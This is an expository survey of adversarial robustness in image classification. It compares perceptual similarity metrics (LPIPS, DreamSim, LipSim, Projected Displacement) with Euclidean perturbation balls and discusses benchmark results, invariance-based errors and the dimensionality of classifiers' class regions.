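The best-performing measure, MAD (Most Apparent Distortion), uses a model of contrast sensitivity and masking to estimate whether faint distortions are visible, and compares the overall appearance of the pictures when distortions are strong. Its advantage over l2 is small here, and a correlation over the full range of ratings does not show how much of that advantage comes from images near the threshold of visibility.

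### Training against LPIPS changes

A measure that describes human vision imperfectly can still be useful for training a classifier. Laidlaw and colleagues modified adversarial training so that the altered pictures lay within an LPIPS radius instead of an l2 radius. They computed LPIPS either from the activations of a fixed AlexNet or from those of the classifier being trained, in which case the measure changed as the classifier learned.

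The table gives accuracies in per cent on 100 ImageNet classes. "All five" is the share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly under each of five attacks: l2, l∞, pixel shifts, recolouring and JPEG changes. None of the LPIPS-trained classifiers was trained on these attacks.

| Changes used in training | Unaltered | l2 attack | All five | Strongest LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 81.7 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
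| l2 | 75.3 | 41.0 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| LPIPS, own activations | 72.6 | 37.7 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 75.7 | 41.0 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

The AlexNet version does as well as l2 training against l2 attacks, and twice as well against the five attacks together. Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation is that the five attacks produce similar LPIPS distances but very different l2 norms, so an l2 radius that covered them all would be too large to train with. On CIFAR-10 the AlexNet version lost more accuracy on unaltered pictures, classifying 71.6% correctly compared with 85.0% for l2 training. Under all the attacks tested together, it classified 27.8% correctly, compared with 4.0% for l2 training.

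The last column of the table shows that, within the LPIPS radius, the strongest attack defeats every classifier almost completely, including the ones trained for that radius. However, people called the two images different in 27% of the pairs made with this attack, which is probably above the JND. Some of those failures therefore involve changes that a careful viewer would see.

Attacks within an LPIPS radius are also harder to carry out than l2 attacks. The steepest step is proportional to (JᵀJ)⁻¹ times the gradient of the loss, and Laidlaw and colleagues approximate it with five rounds of an iterative method. The region within the radius may not be convex, so no simple formula gives the nearest point inside it. They compared two ways to approximate that point. One moves back along the straight line to the original until the picture is within the radius, and the other uses Newton's method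 to look for a closer point. Against the same classifier, one of their attacks reduced accuracy to 45.2% with the first approximation and 28.7% with the second, so testing with only the first would have overestimated robustness by 16.5 points.

### Small changes can fool the measures

LPIPS relies on a neural network, and small perturbations to an image can change a network's activations as well as its labels. Ghildyal and Liu took the BAPPS triples on which everyone agreed and attacked the version that people had judged closer to the reference. An attack succeeded if the measure then ranked that version as further away. One attack, PGD, could change each pixel value by at most 3.8 levels, and another could change only one pixel. The success rates cover only triples on which the measure agreed with people before the attack.

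| Measure | Agreement with people before the attack | PGD succeeds | One-pixel attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 80% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 67% |

Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the perturbations were imperceptible. Their judgment is plausible for the PGD attacks on LPIPS, since the successful ones had an average RMS change of 1.3 levels, but doubtful for the one-pixel attack, because the pictures were only 64 by 64 pixels.

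Plain l2 resists PGD comparatively well because a perturbation can never change an l2 distance by more than the perturbation's own l2 norm. So an attacker can reverse the ranking only if the two versions were almost equally far from the reference. LPIPS has no useful limit of this kind. DISTS, another measure built on a neural network, resists PGD even better than l2, so using a network doesn't always make a measure fragile. But DISTS fails two times out of three when a single pixel changes.

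The fragility of LPIPS matters for robustness research because a classifier that is robust to changes within a given LPIPS distance may still fail on an invisible change whose LPIPS distance is larger.

### LipSim and the return of the l2 bound

Newer measures have the same weakness. DreamSim joins the outputs of three large vision networks into one vector and defines the distance between two pictures as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It agrees with people 96% of the time on NIGHT, which, like BAPPS, is a collection of human similarity choices. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) altered the reference pictures to fool DreamSim, and agreement fell to 46% at an l2 radius of 0.5 and to 1% at a radius of 2. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 0.5 allows an RMS change of a third of a level.

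They then trained a replacement, LipSim, to imitate DreamSim with a network whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Its output vectors also have length 1, so the cosine is just a dot product. Changing x₁ by δ therefore changes its distance to x₂ by

|(f(x₁ + δ) − f(x₁))ᵀf(x₂)| ≤ ‖f(x₁ + δ) − f(x₁)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

The first inequality holds because f(x₂) has length 1, and the second because f is 1-Lipschitz. LipSim thus has the same protection as the l2 distance. A certificate for rankings follows. If d(x, x₀) exceeds d(x, x₁) by a margin m, the order cannot reverse for any change to x with an l2 norm below

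R = m / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂.

With distances of 0.30 and 0.20, and output vectors that are 0.4 apart, R is 0.25.

| Agreement with people on NIGHT (%) | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 46.3 | 16.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| LipSim | 85.6 | 82.9 | 79.8 | 72.2 | 61.8 |

The guarantee lowers agreement on unattacked images by about ten percentage points. The proved figures are also lower than those in the table, which come from attacks that may have missed some harmful changes. A version of LipSim with 85.6% agreement has certificates for 62.9% of choices at a radius of 0.14 and 11.2% at 0.42.

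The bound brings back part of the Euclidean assumption. For vectors of length 1, the distance 1 − f(x)ᵀf(z) equals half the squared l2 distance between them, so the bound limits LipSim's distance between a picture and its altered copy to at most ‖δ‖₂²/2. A dark grey dot on a black background, with an l2 norm of 0.5, can therefore score at most 0.125, the same limit as for an even change of that norm. In Sharif and colleagues' terms, Ghazanfari and colleagues keep the claim that closeness in l2 is sufficient for similarity but drop the claim that it is necessary. LipSim can give a low score to a change with a large l2 norm, but it cannot give a high score to one with a small l2 norm, however visible.

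### A certificate in LPIPS distance

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, obtained what they believe are the first certificates stated in LPIPS distance itself. Their classifier stores a set of learned examples, called prototypes, and gives each picture the label of the nearest one. Suppose the nearest prototype with the correct label is at distance a, and the nearest with a wrong label at distance b. Moving the picture by r can increase a by at most r and reduce b by at most r, so the label stays the same as long as

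r < (b − a)/2.

The argument needs only the triangle inequality, which LPIPS satisfies in this form because it is a Euclidean distance between activation vectors. For example, distances of 0.4 and 1.0 give a certified radius of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, Voráček and Hein certified a higher accuracy than Laidlaw and colleagues had measured under attack. The certificate is valid for every picture in the LPIPS ball, but an invisible change that greatly alters AlexNet's activations can fall outside the ball, where the certificate does not apply.

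### Projected Displacement

In 2025, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, replaced visibility with a different criterion: how far does a perturbation go towards changing the true label? They call a direction u, a vector of l2 length 1, unsafe at a picture x if moving far enough along it produces a picture with another true label. Let g(x, u) be the distance to the point where the label first changes. The Projected Displacement of δ is the largest value, over all unsafe directions, of

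max(δᵀu, 0) / g(x, u).

The numerator is the length of the part of δ that points along u, so the measure depends on both the size and direction of δ. δ and −δ can therefore have different values. The measure also depends on x, because different pictures have different unsafe directions. Any change that alters the true label has a value of at least 1, so a perfect classifier would be robust to every change with a value below 1.

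Nobody knows all the true labels, so Muthukumar and colleagues approximate. They choose 50 training pictures from each class and treat the direction from x to each picture z of another class as unsafe. They also assume that the label changes halfway there. The measure then becomes the largest value, over these pictures, of

max(0, 2 · δᵀ(z − x) / ‖z − x‖₂²).

If x = (0.20, 0.60) and there is a single picture z = (0.80, 0.60) from another class, raising the first pixel of x by 0.3 brings it halfway to z and has a value of 1. The same change to the second pixel has the same l2 norm but a value of 0.

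The allowed region is convex, since each z contributes one flat boundary. An attacker whose perturbation exceeds the limit can scale it down to fit, as in l2, or compute the nearest allowed point with an iterative method. But the region has no overall size limit. With 1,000 classes, the method uses 49,950 directions, while an ImageNet picture has 150,528 values. This leaves more than 100,000 dimensions in which a change of any size measures 0, limited only by the range of valid pixel values.

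To test the measure, Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, compression and fog, at five strengths to 5,000 photographs. They compared the results with differences between photographs of different classes. Both Projected Displacement and DreamSim gave most corruptions lower values than changes of class, but l∞ did not. The separation is imperfect. In their example of a rose hip, noise has a value of 0.82, stronger colour 0.38 and a change that alters the label 3.16, but motion blur, which leaves the fruit recognisable, has a value of 1.30. All four changes have an l∞ norm of 240 levels and are obvious, so a low value does not mean that people cannot see the change.

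Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six robust classifiers with an l∞ limit of 16/255, first alone and then with a limit on Projected Displacement as well. Adding the second limit raised accuracy from 25% to 32% for the best classifier and from 4% to 17% for the worst, which then ranked above another classifier. Some rise was inevitable because the second limit only removes perturbations. The attack may also have been too weak. They ran a standard l∞ attack and then moved its result into the allowed region, and they acknowledge that attacks designed for the new limit often find more failures.

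The approximation can also give too low a value to small changes that alter the label. In the earlier example, changing one pixel turns a 6 into a 5. If all the stored digits, including the 5s, are at least 10 away from this 6 in l2, the formula gives the change a value of at most 2 × 1/100 = 0.02. The exact definition would give it at least 1.

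## What does robustness within a Euclidean ball establish?

Suppose an evaluator tests a classifier at an image x and finds no perturbation with an l2 norm below ε that changes the label. This result is about B, the ball of radius ε around x. Readers usually want to conclude that the label also stays the same throughout V, the set of images that a given observer cannot tell from x.

The reader's conclusion follows if V lies entirely inside B. If B lies inside V, any change in the ball that fools the classifier is one nobody would see, so the classifier has a real fault, however crude the metric. Both inferences are safe only if B and V are the same set. No radius makes them the same, because the participants in Sen and colleagues' experiment noticed changes at very different l2 norms.

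If the radius is small, a failure therefore still shows that a change people cannot see fools the classifier, but a success establishes little about such changes in general. For example, adding three levels to every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image is a change with an l2 norm of 0.65, which is outside the usual radius of 0.5, although hardly anyone would notice it. A classifier with a perfect score at 0.5 could still fail on the changed image. A ball large enough to contain all such changes would also contain some that people can easily see.

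Failures are also easier to check than successes, because a failure is a single picture, while a success is a claim about every picture in the ball, which is more than people can look at. The evaluator can show people the failure next to the original. If they cannot tell the two apart, the classifier is at fault, whatever the Euclidean distance between them.

### The best results at a radius of 0.5

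Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, rank classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone finds one. As of December 2026, their l2 table for CIFAR-10 has these leading entries from each year, in per cent:

| Network | Unaltered pictures | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| Best of 2019 | 90.8 | 69.2 |
| Best of 2020 | 94.7 | 80.5 |
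| Best of 2021 | 95.7 | 82.3 |
| Best of 2023 | 95.5 | 85.0 |
| Best of 2024 | 95.5 | 84.3 |

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) set the record of 84.97% in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, using training images generated by a diffusion model. The table has no entries from after June 2024, so it may be missing newer networks that do better.

The leading network correctly labels 9,554 of the 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set. Attacks within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 change its answer on 1,057 of those 9,554. Changes this small should rarely alter how people label a picture, so nearly all of the changed answers are real mistakes, even if some of the changes to the pictures are visible.

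Stronger attacks have already lowered some scores. On the l∞ board of RobustBench, one network from 2021 kept 71.3% accuracy under AutoAttack but 64.2% under an attack that used a related network. Another lost first place when a stronger attack cut its score from 75.3% to 73.1%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists it as the most robust, at 75.3%. Stronger attacks cannot lower the accuracy certified by smoothing, but smoothing certificates cover far fewer pictures at this radius, and the ranking generally excludes classifiers that use randomness.

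Bunzel studies how much accuracy robust networks lose on unaltered pictures. The 20 robust networks in the l2 table average 7.7 percentage points below the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.5%, and 3.5 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. For l∞ at 8/255, the two gaps are 12.0 and 7.6 points. Bunzel attributes the smaller l2 gaps to a radius of 0.5 being the weaker threat, and the best l∞ score, 73.7%, is also lower than the best l2 score. But neither ball contains the other, and although the scores show which ball is easier to defend, they don't measure which is closer to the set of changes people miss.

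Croce and colleagues have no l2 table for ImageNet. Their best l∞ score there is 59.7%, at 4/255. That result also covers an l2 ball of the same radius, about 0.016, but no larger one. Researchers do train l2-robust networks on images of this size. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) used seven, trained against three-step PGD attacks. Other comparisons use l∞-trained networks, such as the four ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), all trained at 4/255. Without a common table of l2 attack results, the certificates are the easiest l2 results to compare on ImageNet.

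### When the picture changes and the answer does not

A classifier can also fail by changing its answer too rarely. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for changes that lead people to label a picture differently while the classifier keeps its old label. They call the changed pictures invariance-based adversarial examples. The program that labels everything "frog" is the extreme case, since it makes this error whenever a picture of a frog is changed into a picture of something else.

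They worked through a less extreme case in l2. One class consists of the points at distance 1 from a centre in 500-dimensional space, and the other of the points at distance 1.3. Their classifier measures the distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and it still scores nearly 100% on random test points. An attacker can take a point of the inner class and increase only the ignored coordinates until it belongs to the outer class. For a typical point this takes an l2 change of about 0.70, and the classifier's answer stays "inner". An attacker can also move a point of the outer class along its own sphere, so that more of its distance from the centre lies in the ignored coordinates. This changes the classifier's answer but not the true class. An evaluator who ran only one of the two attacks would find no weakness in one of the classes.

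The flaw in that classifier did not come from robustness training. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that such training can cause flaws of this kind. Let ε*(x) be the length of the shortest change that gives x a new true label, and let x₂ be the picture it leads to. Suppose that some other picture x₁ is further from x than x₂ is, but still has the label of x. Then there are two choices of radius:

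- With ε below ε*(x), the ball leaves out x₁, and the classifier may get it wrong.
- With ε above ε*(x), the ball includes x₂, and a robust classifier must get it wrong.

The trade-off limits what training within a ball can guarantee, but it does not rule out a good classifier. A classifier that agreed with people everywhere would classify both pictures correctly and be robust at x up to exactly ε*(x).

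Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every picture with the same label as x is closer to x than every picture with a different label. They prove that finding such a distance is as hard as classification itself. With an aligned distance, one stored example per class would be enough to classify any picture, because the nearest example would always have the right label. But this standard is so extreme that even a perfect model of human vision would fail it. In a slow cross-fade from a cat to a truck, the last frame that people call a cat looks almost the same as the next frame and quite unlike most other cats. The evidence against l2 is instead that it orders pictures badly around ordinary photographs, which are nowhere near such a border.

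### Digits that people relabelled

Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits to find out how often this happens. For each test digit, their program searched the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the test digit towards it. For the l0 version, it then kept only the clusters of changed pixels that seemed necessary. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with untouched ones, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

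| Limit on the change | Made by | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| l0, about 26 pixels | program | 55% |
| l∞, 0.3 | program | 21% |
| l∞, 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| l∞, 0.4 | program | 37% |
| l∞, 0.4 | hand | 88% |

They then gave the digits whose label had changed to several networks. These are the shares on which each network agreed with the new human label:

| Training | l0 | l∞, 0.3 | l∞, 0.4 |
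|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial, l∞ radius 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial, l2 radius 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The network with l2 training agreed with people less often than the undefended one in every column. The changes exceeded its training radius of 2, so this is consistent with robustness within that ball, but the training had also made the network less likely to change its answer outside the ball. Tramèr and colleagues found the same in l∞, where training at a radius of 0.2 made networks worse on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

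Neither team limited l2 distance in its human study, but the l0 figures can be converted. Changing k grey pixels gives an l2 norm of at most √k. Half of the successful l0 alterations changed 25 pixels or fewer, so at least 28 of the 100 digits acquired a new label within an l2 distance of 5. Shi-Garrier and colleagues set their Euclidean radius for MNIST at 5.6. A network that was fully robust at that radius would have to mislabel all 28 altered digits. The same problem arises with photographs. Sharif and colleagues misled people with CIFAR-10 pictures at an l2 distance of 6, so a network that was robust at a larger radius would have to give the wrong answer for many of them.

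A mathematical proof of robustness does not guarantee that a network will agree with people. One of the networks was certified as 87% accurate on MNIST for l∞ changes of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 digits at that limit, it returned the original test label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 handmade digits, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it establishes only that the network's label stays fixed, and the changes had altered which label people thought was right.

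Such a network can still score well on the ordinary test set because MNIST contains few in-between digits. Its digits are centred and tidy, so crude cues work. One example from Tramèr and colleagues is the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and survives l∞ changes of 0.4, but has little to do with whether a shape is an 8. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training made the networks' labels match people's more often, though still less often than the undefended network's did.

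They chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had achieved robustness at large radii. For ImageNet they give two illustrations and no human study. In one, an l2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, and in the other, a change of 22 replaces a hermit crab with a strawberry. Next to each they show random noise of the same norm, which they call imperceptible. That is doubtful, because these norms correspond to an RMS change of roughly 9 to 15 levels, depending on the size of the pictures, and participants in other studies noticed much weaker attack noise. But their argument depends only on the picture still showing a goldfinch after the noise is added, which it does.

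The problem is worse for small objects. Repainting a 10-by-10-pixel object with an RMS change of 0.3 in its colour values gives an l2 norm of 5.2, whatever the size of the photograph. A ball large enough to contain the change to the whole panda picture that people did not notice would also contain many such repaintings.

Errors of this kind can occur only if the ball is large enough to contain pictures with a different label. They are no danger within a ball of truly invisible changes, and probably a minor one at a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that some CIFAR-10 defences already use too large a radius. These defences aim for l∞ robustness at 32/255, which allows changes with an l2 norm of up to 7.0.

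### How close is every picture to every class?

The trade-off concerns the choice of ball. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the trouble in the classifier instead. For each class, they consider the set of all images to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9, and call it the network's perceptual manifold. To sample from it, they start with random noise and follow the gradient until the probability is high enough. They then measure how many directions the samples spread in with the participation ratio,

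(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where D is the number of pixel values and the λs are the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix. The ratio is D if the samples vary equally in every direction, and 1 if they vary in only one.

Samples from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network spread in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of one class spread in about 10. A second estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gives at least 500 dimensions for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's samples spread in over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, gave similarly high figures for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters, and the samples for both looked like noise.

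Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model to connect dimension with distance. Replace the network's set by a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions and a random centre in the pixel box. The expected squared l2 distance from a random point to it is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, so nothing reduces the average squared difference of 1/6 between random points. In the other d directions the gap has a length of about √(d/6), and the ellipsoid reaches out R towards the point.

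They drew the semi-axes evenly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. For d = 20 the squared distance is about 500, almost the same as the 512 between two random points. For d = 3,072 it falls to about 50 in their simulation. (The formula itself gives about 11, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and so overlooks the short axes.)

As lengths, these are about 22 and 7. A perturbation of length 7 on CIFAR-10 has an RMS change of 33 levels and is 14 times as long as the benchmark radius. The toy model explains why more dimensions bring a class closer, but not why networks fail at perturbations of length 0.5 or less. In 18 real CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, the squared distance from random noise to a class fell further, from about 600 for the sets with the lowest dimension to nearly zero for those with the highest. Distances from real photographs were slightly smaller and followed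 the same pattern.

The main prediction, that robust accuracy rises as dimension falls, also held across the 18 networks. Salvatore and colleagues took the accuracies from the l∞ ranking at 8/255, so this part of the test did not measure robustness in l2. A network with 43% robust accuracy had participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class. The most robust networks had an average ratio of about 250, which is still 25 times the figure for photographs. In one with 71% robust accuracy, the ratios for deer, dog and horse were 80, 133 and 140, and some samples from those classes looked like the animals.

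Strictly speaking, the set of images to which a network assigns a probability above 0.9 has full dimension, whether or not the network is robust. The network's probabilities vary continuously with the pixels, so around each image in the set there is a small region, extending in all 3,072 directions, where the probability is still above 0.9. The set of all images that people would confidently call a cat also has full dimension, since people would still see a cat after a little noise in any direction. The figure of 10 or 20 describes the photographs in a dataset, which are a small part of what people would accept. A fairer comparison would sample from everything that people accept.

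The participation ratio also measures how widely samples spread, not how much space they fill. For example, the 3,072 images that each have one value at 1 and all others at 0 have a participation ratio of 3,071, yet they are isolated points. The evidence from distances is more direct. Almost any image is a short Euclidean distance from one that an ordinary network confidently classifies as a cat.

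### Is the classifier at fault, or the norm?

In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022), Ali Borji argued that the bound on the perturbation had made the problem contrived. Borji said researchers should relax the bound and look for models that also withstand visible changes, such as rotation, blur and occlusion.

Classifiers fail even when the radius is so small that nobody could object to it, which should not happen if the formulation were the main problem. Szegedy and colleagues fooled AlexNet with an average RMS change of less than two levels, and the accuracy of the ordinary network in the RobustBench table falls from 94.8% to zero at an RMS change of 2.3 levels. These would still be failures under a better metric, and they fit the account of Salvatore and colleagues.

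The evidence is mixed on whether a network that improves within the ball also improves outside it, as it should if the classifier were the only problem. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network got 74% right, and three networks with l∞ training got between 22% and 39%. Over the full set of corruptions, though, an ordinary network scores 73.5%, while one design scores 82.8% with l∞ training and 88.2% with l2 training. Both trained networks had extra training data, which probably accounts for some of the gain. The benefit is smaller against changes that an attacker chooses. The l2-trained ImageNet classifier of Laidlaw and colleagues withstood all five of their attacks on only 12% of pictures.

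Borji is therefore right that success within the ball is a poor guide to the rest of vision, but it would be wrong to conclude that classifiers learn nothing from training with such a bound. The networks whose samples began to look like deer and horses were trained with only a simple l∞ limit. The digits show that this training stops helping at the radius where people start to see something else.

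The claim that dimension causes the fragility has not been tested directly. All the robust networks in the comparison became robust through training against perturbations, which could reduce dimension as a side effect. A researcher could train a network to keep its perceptual manifolds low-dimensional, without specifying a perturbation radius in the training objective, and then test it against l2 perturbations and rotations. If the network withstood both, Salvatore and colleagues would have evidence that dimension is the cause, and Borji would have an example of a model that is robust without being trained on a bound.
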